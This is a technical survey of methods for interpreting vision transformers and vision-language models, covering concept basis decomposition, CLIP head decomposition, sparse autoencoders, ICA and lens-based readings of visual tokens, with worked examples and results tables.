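A heatmap has one number per patch, so if it highlights a patch of lawn in a photograph of a dog, it doesn't show whether the model took the colour green, the texture of grass or some information about the dog from that position. Basis decomposition is meant to identify this information by writing a vector as a weighted sum of directions that each have a meaning. Finding a sum is easy, because any vector can be split into components in countless ways, but it is much harder to show that one particular set of components matters to the model and has the right labels.

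### Splitting a class score into concepts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, developed an early version for convolutional networks. The last layer of such a network scores a class by multiplying the image's feature vector a by the class's weight vector w and adding a constant b. Zhou and colleagues write w as a weighted sum of concept vectors q plus a remainder r:

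w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

The class score then splits in the same way:

score = s₁(q₁ · a) + … + sₙ(qₙ · a) + r · a + b

The concept vectors come from Broden, a dataset in which people have outlined objects and their parts. For each of 660 concepts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect the concept at a single location in the network's features. The classifier's weights, centred and scaled to length 1, became the concept vector. For each class, a greedy search repeatedly added the concept that most shortened the remainder, then refitted all the coefficients. The search allowed only positive coefficients, because "not a sofa" is harder to interpret than "sofa".

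Suppose a network has three features and its class "dog" has the weight vector w = (2.6, 0.8, 1). The dictionary holds two concepts, "fur" with the vector (1, 0, 0) and "grass" with the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). The best fit to w is 2 × fur + 1 × grass, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1). An image with feature values a = (3, 1, 2) scores 10.6 before the constant is added. Each concept contributes its coefficient times the dot product of its vector with a, so fur contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and grass contributes 1 × 2.6 = 2.6. The remainder contributes the other 2. About a quarter of the score is therefore attributed to grass.

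A concept's contribution depends on which other concepts the researcher included in the dictionary. If the dictionary held only "fur", the coefficient for "fur" would be 2.6 and its contribution would rise from 6 to 7.8, even though the classifier and the image would be the same. The vectors for "fur" and "grass" overlap, so without "grass" in the dictionary, part of the representation that had been assigned to "grass" is assigned to "fur".

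In one photograph of a topiary garden, "hedge" supplied 21% of the score, "palm" 8%, "tail" 7% and "sheep" 5%, while the remainder supplied 46%. "Tail" and "sheep" may reflect hedges cut into the shape of animals. Each concept also has its own heatmap, because these networks average their features over all locations before the last layer. This way of making heatmaps doesn't carry over to a vision transformer whose classification head uses only the class token.

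The terms in an explanation would add up to the score for any set of vectors, including random ones, so the sum is no evidence for the labels, though Zhou and colleagues call the explanations faithful because of it. They evaluated the explanations by asking crowdworkers which of two seemed more reasonable, which measures plausibility. On average, the workers preferred theirs to Grad-CAM and two other methods. They did not test the concepts by intervention. Deleting a term would not test its label, because the score would fall by exactly that term whatever the label was.

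The search gives the same components every time for a fixed network and dictionary, but it leaves a large remainder, which averaged 65.9% for a ResNet-50 network that classifies scenes. Zhou and colleagues warn that even a vast dictionary might not remove this remainder, because a network may use visual features that match no human concept.

### Splitting CLIP's output by source

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split a vector by where its parts came from before trying to name them. Because of the residual stream, CLIP's final image vector is the sum of a starting vector and one term for each attention layer and each feed-forward network. The attention terms split further, by head and by the token that supplied the information:

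c(i, l, h) = P aᵢ W xᵢ

Here aᵢ is the attention weight that the class token gives to token i in head h of layer l, and xᵢ is the vector of token i before that layer. W combines the head's value and output matrices, and P projects the result into the space that CLIP shares with text. Summing the terms over all tokens gives each head's contribution, while summing them over heads and layers gives the contribution of each position in the image. The final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, but Gandelsman and colleagues can apply the same number to every term for a given image, so the sum stays exact.

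Mean ablation tests which terms matter by replacing a term with its average over many images, which removes the term's information about the specific image. Ablating all the feed-forward terms at once lowered a Large model's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a significant effect.

These results cover only direct contributions to the image representation. If a head in layer 5 detects fur and a head in layer 22 passes that information to the class token, the decomposition attributes the whole contribution to layer 22. Replacing the layer 5 term in the final sum changes little because later layers have already received the original output, so early layers may still be essential.

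Gandelsman and colleagues make a heatmap by comparing each position's total contribution to the image representation with the vector of a caption such as "An image of a dog". On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, these maps classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 69.2% for the relevance propagation method of Chefer and colleagues and 65.7% for raw attention. Agreement with outlines is again a measure of plausibility. The maps also show the positions from which the last layers took information, but that information may have originated elsewhere in the image. A different method compares each patch's own final token with the caption, and in CLIP its scores are usually higher for the background than for the object.

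### Naming a head's directions with sentences

The contribution of a head is a vector in the space CLIP shares with text, so a sentence can label a direction in it. Gandelsman and colleagues choose the sentences with an algorithm called TextSpan:

1. Calculate the head's contribution for each image in a large set.
2. Encode a pool of candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each sentence vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
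3. For each sentence, take the dot product with the head's output for every image, and calculate how much the results vary.
4. Select the sentence with the highest variance.
5. Remove that sentence's direction from the head's outputs and from all the sentence vectors.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the list has the desired length.

Step 5 prevents the list from filling with synonyms. For example, a head might output (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1) for four images, with a pool containing "red" at (1, 0), "scarlet" at (0.8, 0.6) and "round" at (0, 1). The variances are 9, 6.12 and 1, so the algorithm selects "red" first. It then removes the first coordinate from the outputs and the pool, which shrinks "scarlet" to (0, 0.6) and reduces its variance to 0.36. "Round" still has a variance of 1, so the algorithm selects it second.

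ChatGPT wrote the pool of 3,498 sentences, including extra ones that the researchers requested for patterns they had already noticed, such as colours. For some heads, the top sentences were very similar. Those for one head in layer 22 describe an arch, a triangle and an oval, and those for another describe single letters. Many other heads had no clear role. TextSpan always selects the best match in the pool, so a head still gets a label even if no sentence describes what it responds to.

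Accuracy was 72.77% with 60 sentences per head and every other part of the representation replaced by its average, compared with 75.25% for the full model. Using 60 sentences compresses each head's output only slightly, even though the vectors have 768 dimensions. Each head in this model moves only 64 numbers per token, so its outputs span at most 64 dimensions, and 60 sentences cover nearly all of them. The sentences also outperformed both random directions and common English words at every list length from 10 to 60, which is better evidence for them than the small loss in accuracy.

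An intervention experiment also supported the labels. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and models often misclassify waterbirds shown on land. Gandelsman and colleagues read the sentence lists, marked the heads that seemed to encode location, and replaced those heads' contributions with their averages. The table shows accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background, and the random column gives the best of five attempts with ten random heads.

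| CLIP model | Original | Random heads removed | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Large | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| Huge | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads helped more than removing random heads in all three models, although in the Base model removing random heads produced more than half of the gain. The experiment supports the roles assigned to a group of heads but doesn't test any single sentence.

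### Models without a text encoder

DINO, DeiT and Swin, a vision transformer whose attention works within small windows, have no text encoder to supply labels. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the approach to them in two steps. One algorithm follows the model's calculation backwards from the final representation, splits it at every linear operation and stops at the nonlinear ones. This yields the direct contribution cᵢ of each attention head and feed-forward network, whatever the architecture. A second algorithm learns a linear map fᵢ for each component, so that together the mapped contributions point in the same direction as CLIP's vector for the same image:

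loss = 1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), z) + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

Here z is CLIP's vector for the image, and I is the identity matrix. Training minimises the average of this loss over many images. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could stretch a minor property of a component until it looked like the main one.

CLIP labels for another model's components are only approximate. They can be checked for DeiT, whose own classification head can label components without CLIP. On average, only 18.5% of the top ten class names that Balasubramanian and colleagues obtained through CLIP exactly matched those from DeiT's head, though some of the others were close. A single map shared by all components did worse, at 8%.

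The components also had less distinct roles. In the models trained on ImageNet, accuracy reached zero only after the direct contributions of more than half of the layers were removed, whereas in CLIP and DINOv2 it collapsed after removing those of the last few. Many components encoded the same property, and individual components of Swin did not respond strongly to any property. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore gave each component a score for each property instead of one label. Replacing the ten components most specific to location with their averages raised worst-group accuracy on a cleaned version of Waterbirds from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO, from 73.3% to 81.5% for DeiT and from 83.4% to 87.1% for Swin.

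### Directions learned from the tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It learns a large set of directions from the tokens themselves and rebuilds each token from a few of them:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ

Here x is a token's vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, and the columns of W_dec are the learned directions. A feature is a direction together with its activation zₖ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the λ term penalises activations so that most are zero.

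The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. If a token is exactly 5 times a direction of length 1, the loss (5 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the activation is 4.5 instead of 5. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a variant that keeps an average of 30 features active per token, out of 24,576 for the Base model of CLIP.

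SAEs rest on the assumption that each token is approximately a sum of a few directions, each with one meaning. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but not meaning. Afterwards, a person or another model usually names each feature based on the patches where it is most active.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Naming a feature after the patches where it is most active can go wrong, because by the later layers a patch's token holds information from other patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature in CLIP that is most active on a patch of background floor. They traced this activation back to the input with AttnLRP, using the feature's activation in place of a class score, and the relevance fell on spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when spilled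 pills appeared together with a frowning face, and they named it "despair".

In an insertion test, restoring patches in order of relevance recovered the feature's activation faster than starting with the patches where the feature was most active. The advantage held across layers, with a small gain even for features that are active where their content appears. Because the test changes the image itself, it is good evidence about what activates a feature, but it does not show that the feature affects CLIP's output.

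Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that activated on patches away from whatever caused the activation were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% in layer 22. These numbers come from small samples and subjective judgements, but they fit the earlier finding that a patch of grass can be decoded as "dog".

### Local and global features

Ro and colleagues separated features by how much each depends on the rest of the image. They took two crops of a photograph, one shifted diagonally by one patch, so that most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels but different surroundings. They compared each feature's activations over the shared patches using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that activation must move to turn one crop's activation map into the other's. They divided this distance by the length of the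 shared grid's diagonal and averaged the result over five images.

The Base model's shared grid is 13 by 13 patches, and its diagonal is taken as 13√2 = 18.4. If all of a feature's activation moves seven patches to the right, its score is 7/18.4 = 0.38. Ro and colleagues set the boundary at 0.14, an average move of 2.6 patches, by looking for a gap in the distribution of scores. With this boundary, 29% of the Base model's features are global, compared with 15% and 32% in two Large models.

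The global features activated mainly on high-norm tokens. In the Base model, their average activation was 83.5 on those tokens and 1.7 on the others. This supports the view that these tokens hold information about the whole image. When the crop shifted by one patch, the high-norm tokens often moved to different patches.

Ro and colleagues also subtracted each group of features from the tokens and trained a new linear classifier on what was left.

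| CLIP model | ImageNet accuracy: all features | Without global | Without local | Segmentation score: all features | Without global | Without local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| Large | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| Large, 336 pixels | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Local features matter for segmentation, which requires a label for every location. The ImageNet results are less consistent, since removing either group of features improved the third model. Each classifier was trained on the edited tokens, so it could have learned to compensate for the missing features. The results therefore show what information the features carry, but not which features CLIP itself relies on.

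### Connecting features across layers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closer to answering that question by linking features to a prediction. It fitted TopK SAEs to every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, and selected SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the tokens. People then annotated about 6,600 features. Features in early layers responded to colours and lines within single patches, and those in later layers responded to object parts and whole objects. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features in every layer easier to interpret than individual neurons.

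The method then builds a graph in which each feature can influence features in the next layer. It estimates the importance of a connection from feature u to feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where m is the class score relative to the average class and u′ is the median activation of u. If u is 4 above its median, raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5, and raising d by 1 raises the score by 0.3, the importance is 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Working back from the last layer, the method keeps the features with the strongest connections to those it has already selected. Researchers call the result a circuit. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit runs from green colour in the early layers, through round shapes and round fruit, to a feature in layer 9 that is specific to this variety.

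The paper tested the circuits by replacing every feature outside them with its median activation. On a scale where 100% means the full model's class score, the circuits retained 94.1% for the supervised model, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Random circuits retained about 30%. In the supervised model, removing a circuit's features from one layer also reduced the activation of its later features by 54.5% on average, but removing random features reduced it by 35.6%. The individual links between features are therefore less certain than the circuit as a whole.

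Despite the high scores, named features may account for less than 94% of a prediction, because each layer of the graph also has a node for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the search can select it. One such node appears in a circuit that detects the left side of objects. The method also averages each feature over all tokens, so a circuit shows which features contributed but not which patches they came from.

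The clearest intervention involved photographs of freight cars, many of which have graffiti on them. The circuit for one image included a graffiti feature. Removing this feature and similar ones for six other classes, each found from a single image, made the model better at telling real members of the class from images showing only the misleading cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. This supports both the feature's label and the claim that the model relied on it.

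### Components inside vision-language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs an image representation almost completely doesn't necessarily split it into components with clear meanings. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found that an ordinary SAE on Qwen2.5-VL explained more than 99% of the variance but often learned features that cover scattered, unrelated patches. For instance, a feature for a park bench was also active on the grass around it.

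Liao and colleagues grouped neighbouring patches that attend strongly to each other into regions, then added penalties that push each feature to cover one whole region. In layer 15, the average overlap between features and regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594. An increase was to be expected, because the regions used to measure overlap came from the same grouping method used in training. The penalties make features easier to read, but they could suppress features that the model really spreads across several objects.

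Features can also respond to both images and text. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) counted 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal features among the first 5,000 features of an SAE in LLaVA-NeXT. The multimodal count ranged from 23 to 223, depending on how similar a feature's visual and textual descriptions had to be. They also raised single features to nearly 20 times the average activation while the model wrote a story. This changed the stories, but the evidence is limited to a few examples at activations far outside the normal range.

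*Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) used independent component analysis (ICA) instead. ICA looks for axes along which the tokens' scores are as statistically independent as possible. Like an SAE, it needs no labels, and it can find properties that a single vocabulary word would not express, such as a token's position. It gives every token a score on every axis, which an SAE does not.

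Researchers fed 740 photographs without any text to Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, and fitted 740 axes to the visual tokens at each layer of the language model. They interpreted each axis from its 100 highest-scoring tokens. An axis counted as selective for an object if most of these tokens showed the same kind of object. It counted as selective for position if the tokens' coordinates varied by less than the size of the image region that one token covers.

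All three models had axes for objects such as zebras and broccoli, and for positions such as the upper left of the image. Object axes were common in the early layers and became rarer towards the middle. In LLaVA and Gemma they became more common again in the later layers, while in Qwen they stayed rare and position axes became much more common. The evidence for colour axes is weaker because it consists of selected examples from Qwen, and the two that Kitano and colleagues show both respond to black regions.

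The share of object axes can fall without the model losing information about objects, because that information may have spread over several axes, none of which passes the test alone. The 740 axes also cover at most 740 of the 4,096 dimensions in Qwen and LLaVA, and Kitano and colleagues do not report how much of the variation lies outside them. They did not intervene on any axis, so their results describe what the tokens encode but don't show whether the models' answers depend on it.

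### Do the same components return in another run?

Both ICA and SAEs start from random numbers, so their components can vary between runs, and it is doubtful that the model uses a component that appears in only one. Kitano and colleagues repeated their analysis of Qwen with five seeds and 74 axes. The shares of object and position axes changed across layers in a similar way each time, although individual axes may have differed.

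SAE features vary considerably with the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a Llama language model and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They conclude that a set of SAE features is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a definitive list of the features the model uses.

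Features can differ between runs even when the information they describe is the same. One SAE might represent a token as equal amounts of "fur" and "brown", two directions at right angles. Another might learn the diagonal between them and represent the same token with one feature, "brown fur". All three features lie in the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that groups of unstable features reflected subspaces that recurred between runs, across several models and types of SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while individual unstable features had little effect.

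For vision models, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching features have the same effect. Li paired the features of two SAEs by the similarity of their directions, removed each member of a pair separately from DINOv2 or SigLIP, a contrastive image-text model, and compared the resulting changes δ₁ and δ₂ in the output tokens:

error = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

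A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A second feature with the same effect at half the strength would just pass. Across three combinations of model, layer and SAE size, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions.

Two features with similar directions can still fail, because they can add the same vector to different patches. At the layer where the features act, the error is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how well their activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 0.48 and the pair fails. In the first test, using this error to predict which pairs would pass gave the wrong answer for at most 1.3% of pairs, so researchers can screen features without running the rest of the model.

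Li's SAEs left about 10% of the variance unexplained in two of the three settings. In one of those two, a middle layer of DINOv2, an average of 552 features were active on each token. A token there has 768 numbers, so this description is hardly simpler than the original. Li trained each SAE on just 4,000 images, whereas Han and colleagues used 500 million patches per layer. It is not yet known whether more data would make the features sparser or more stable.

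## Can visual tokens inside a language model be read as words?

Visual tokens in a VLM have the same length as word vectors, so researchers can look for the words that a visual token most resembles. The language model's vocabulary supplies the labels, whereas with independent component analysis researchers have to work out what each axis means. But the labels depend on which vectors represent the words, and the most obvious choice makes visual tokens look much less like words than other measures do.

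### Three sets of reference vectors

Krojer and colleagues describe three ways of labelling a visual token as versions of one procedure:

1. Score the token's vector h against every vector in a reference set.
2. Keep the references with the highest scores.
3. Return the words or sentences attached to them.

The first version takes its references from the input embedding matrix, the table where the language model looks up each word's starting vector. It scores each row by its cosine similarity to h. Many rows represent only fragments of words, so "belfry" is split into "b", "elf" and "ry".

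The logit lens uses the output matrix instead, with which the model converts its last vector into a prediction of the next word. If uᵥ is the row for word v, the probability of word w is

p(w | h) = exp(u_w · h) / Σᵥ exp(uᵥ · h)

The model makes this calculation only after its last layer, but the logit lens applies it to the vector from any layer. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and a patch scored 4 for "dog", 2 for "grass" and 0 for "sky". Their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Plotting the probability of "dog" at every patch gives a heatmap for that word.

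LatentLens, which Krojer and colleagues propose, takes its reference vectors from words in whole sentences. It runs a large set of captions through the same language model and stores each word's vector at eight layers. At these layers, the model has already combined each word with the words before it, so the vector for "clocks" in "large stone tower with gold clocks" can carry information about the tower. The best match for a visual token from one layer may come from any of the eight.

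The captions are 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions from the Visual Genome dataset. For each vocabulary entry, LatentLens keeps at most 20 contexts per layer. Building the index takes about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes for each language model. Visual Genome has few captions from specialised fields such as medical imaging, so labels in those fields may be poor.

### How many tokens get a fitting word

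Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs by pairing each of three language models (OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen2, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connector, using detailed captions, and froze everything else. Because the language model couldn't adapt to images, any resemblance between visual tokens and text had to come from the encoder and the connector. They also tested six released VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

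GPT-5 judged the labels for 100 visual tokens per layer. For each token, it received the photograph, with a box around the token and its eight neighbours, and the five best-matching words. The token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, was related in meaning to something there, or named something elsewhere in the image. For LatentLens, GPT-5 received only the matched words, without their sentences, because it judged whole sentences inconsistently. Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement.

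Averaged over the 15 models and all layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the input embedding matrix and 24% with the logit lens. Results for the two older methods also varied much more between models. The embedding matrix gave fitting words for 34% to 62% of tokens in the OLMo models but for under 20% in the Qwen2 models. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine trained models, then reached 60% to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% across all layers of the nine models.

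The table shows four of the nine models. The tuned lens is the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. The last column gives a language model's rating of each VLM's captions.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens | Caption quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 + SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
| Llama 3 + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
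| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

### Why the logit lens can return the next word

A language model's output matrix turns the vector at one position into a prediction for the next position. After the word "couch", for instance, a good final vector favours a likely continuation such as "potato", not necessarily "couch" itself. A frozen language model processes visual tokens the same way, although no word has to follow them. When Krojer and colleagues tested images of printed text, LatentLens returned "couch" for a patch showing that word, while the logit lens returned a continuation, either "potato" or "es" (as in "couches").

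The tuned lens doesn't solve the problem, because its corrections are trained to reproduce the final layer's predictions. If those predictions are about what might come next, reproducing them more accurately doesn't give a better description of the patch.

The logit lens also favours some words regardless of the image. Its score is a dot product, so a word whose output vector is twice as long scores twice as high at the same angle. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias after connecting an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. In photographs of cats without any dogs, "dog" scored higher than "cat" on the cat's patches until about layer 45 of 78.

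### Visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens records which layer each matching text vector comes from. Visual tokens that have just entered the language model mostly match text vectors from its middle layers. In OLMo paired with SigLIP, most of the best matches for these tokens come from layer 8. All six released models show this jump to later layers, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap, although in Qwen2-VL it only reaches layer 4.

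This is probably because text and images enter the language model at different stages of processing. The starting vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, and it takes several layers of the model to distinguish a riverbank from a financial institution. A visual token has already passed through an image encoder, where attention combined the patch with its surroundings. Visual tokens also change less than text tokens inside the language model. In the nine trained models, a visual token's cosine similarity to its starting vector often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while a text token's often falls below 0.4 by layer 4.

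This would explain why the input embedding matrix works poorly, since it holds words before they have any context. Lee and colleagues found an extreme case in GLM-5.2, where the cosine similarity between a visual token and its closest word embedding averaged 0.059, barely above the 0.057 for random vectors. But labels with low similarity can still be meaningful. Krojer and colleagues saw many fitting words at similarities between about 0.07 and 0.15 when OLMo was paired with CLIP.

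The jump may be partly an artefact in some models. In Qwen2 paired with SigLIP, the best matches come from layer 16 whichever layer the visual token is taken from. This could mean that layer 16 holds the most similar meanings, or that some of its vectors are close to almost every other vector.

### Hub neighbours

A few text vectors distorted some of the LatentLens results because they were the nearest neighbour of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Two of the larger released models, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters and LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion, averaged only 33% to 35%, compared with 86% for the smaller Molmo. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to these vectors, which are called hubs.

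A hub can arise when all visual tokens share a large component. Suppose vectors have two dimensions, a dog patch is (10, 1) and a grass patch is (10, −1). The text vectors are (1, 2) for "dog", (1, −2) for "grass" and (5, 0) for an unrelated word. Each patch has a cosine similarity of 0.53 with its own word but 0.995 with the unrelated word, so the unrelated word is the best match for both.

Krojer and colleagues removed the hubs by subtracting each dimension's average from its values and dividing the results by that dimension's standard deviation, separately for visual tokens and text. If the visual averages are (10, 0) with standard deviations of 1, the dog patch becomes (0, 1). If the text averages are (2, 0) with standard deviations of 2, "dog" becomes (−0.5, 1) and the unrelated word becomes (1.5, 0). Their similarities to the dog patch are now 0.89 and 0. With this correction, the two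 large models and Qwen2-VL stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers, on the same images and with the same judge.

The models hadn't changed, so the earlier drop came from how LatentLens measured similarity and isn't evidence that larger models store less readable information.

### Allowing for the later layers

The Jacobian lens tries to correct the logit lens for the processing that a vector has yet to undergo. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final vector would change if one number in an earlier vector increased slightly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the method as

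J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U N(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, W_U is the output matrix and N is the model's final normalisation. The average covers many inputs and positions.

Suppose the output vector is (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 0) for "grass", and the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. If a token's vector is (1, 0) in an early layer, the logit lens labels it "grass". The Jacobian lens first converts the vector to (0, 1) and so labels it "dog", the word the vector would favour at the output.

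Lee and colleagues found this kind of disagreement on photographs of dogs on grass. With the logit lens, "dog" scored higher than "grass" on the dog's patches only from the middle layers of GLM-5.2, much as Neo and colleagues had found in LLaVA. With the Jacobian lens, the dog's patches favoured "dog" from layer 12, while most grass patches still favoured "grass". When a word appears late in the logit lens, that may therefore show when the information reaches the output matrix's coordinates, which can be long after it is present in the model. The evidence comes from a few images and a choice between two words. In smaller systems built on Qwen3, the Jacobian lens worked poorly, and the logit lens did better in the late layers.

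The average image vector can also obscure the words specific to each image. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, applied a Jacobian lens to Qwen3-VL and found that words such as "photo" and "image" ranked near the top for almost every picture. When they subtracted the average vector of ordinary photographs before reading each image, object names ranked much higher. Even then, object names were harder to read just after the image entered the language model than at the end of the encoder, and they became easier to read again in later layers.

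### Training tokens to match their labels

Another response to poor logit-lens maps is to change the model until the maps improve. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL with an extra term called Logit Lens Loss. Each training image comes with a box around a named object. For the object's name w, the loss is

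L = mean inside the box of −log p(w | h) + mean outside the box of −log(1 − p(w | h))

Here p is the logit-lens probability at the last layer. If the probability of "cat" is 0.5 at every token inside the box and 0.1 outside, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. If training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.12. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki added half of this loss to the usual next-word prediction loss.

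| Test | LLaVA-1.5, without → with the loss | Qwen2.5-VL, without → with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of map and object outline (RefCOCOg) | 51.1% → 60.2% | 54.5% → 65.9% |
| Accuracy on whether an object is present (POPE) | 90.0% → 92.4% | 90.5% → 93.9% |
| Median error when pointing to an object | 12.95 → 9.21 pixels | 6.95 → 6.30 pixels |
| General questions about images (VQAv2) | 78.9% → 79.0% | 80.6% → 80.9% |

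The better maps explain the fine-tuned model, not the original one. The original model's tokens may have held information in places where the new loss suppresses it. The loss also teaches the model what the maps should look like. It trains a patch of grass in a corner of the dog's box to decode as "dog", and trains a patch just outside the box not to, even if the original model had moved information about the dog there. Overlap with hand-drawn outlines then measures how well this training worked. It is evidence that the maps are plausible, although Esmaeilkhani and Latecki call them more faithful.

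Using the last layer makes faithfulness harder to establish, because the visual tokens' vectors at that layer cannot affect the answer. The same is true of the final patch tokens in a classifier that uses only the class token. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki make a related point, showing that ordinary training sends no learning signal to the visual tokens' last-layer vectors.

The better answers must therefore come from changes to weights that also affect earlier layers or the text tokens. Applying the loss to middle layers, where visual tokens can still affect the answer, gave 91.4% on POPE instead of 93.9%. Extra information in the boxes may account for some of the gain, because the comparison model was trained for POPE on yes-or-no questions alone. The loss raised Qwen2.5-VL's POPE score less, from 86.3% to 87.9%, when the model was trained only on RefCOCO, where the usual training also included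 the boxes as written coordinates.

### From a matching word to a used meaning

LatentLens leaves the model unchanged, but its 68% depends on a lenient test. If each of five unrelated words had a one in ten chance of fitting something in a photograph, at least one would fit 41% of the time. Many of the most common labels, such as "white", "black" and "background", suit many photographs. When Krojer and colleagues stopped training a connector after 100 of 12,000 steps, only 12% of its tokens were interpretable, which suggests that chance matches are much rarer than 41%. A stricter check would be to give the judge words retrieved for a different photograph, since those words would still come from a fully trained model.

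In the nine trained models, about 70% to 75% of the matches named something visible in the marked region, and just 11% to 15% named something elsewhere in the image. The rest were only related in meaning.

Even a perfect match between a visual token and a word would not show that the model uses what the word describes. In the table of four models, the one with the highest LatentLens score writes the worst captions. DINOv2 was trained without text, and all three models built on it write poor captions, although their visual tokens are about as interpretable as those from CLIP or SigLIP. The DINOv2 tokens may lack details that a single word doesn't capture, or the language model may fail to use the information in them.

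The words also vary between equally good models. When Krojer and colleagues retrained one connector from a different random start, an average of only 2.5 of a token's five best matches stayed the same, although the new matches had similar meanings. When they trained the connector to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points, and the remaining labels were mostly generic words such as "upper". So readable tokens are partly a product of training a model to write captions.

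Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether the labels influence what a model does. They tried deleting either interpretable or uninterpretable tokens and comparing the captions, but some of the language models behaved strangely, and they considered the results too preliminary to publish. They expect pushing tokens towards other labels would often change the model's answer.

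Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the Jacobian lens. They added the direction for "cat" to the visual tokens covering a dog, at a fifth of the tokens' usual length. In GLM-5.2, "cat" then overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, and the model still reported the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12. Adding random directions or the output vector for "cat" made "cat" overtake "dog" in at most one of 24 trials. The test favours the Jacobian direction because that direction is defined as the small change that most raises the score of "cat" on average. The test shows that adding a Jacobian direction can change the model's answer, but not that the original answer relied on one.

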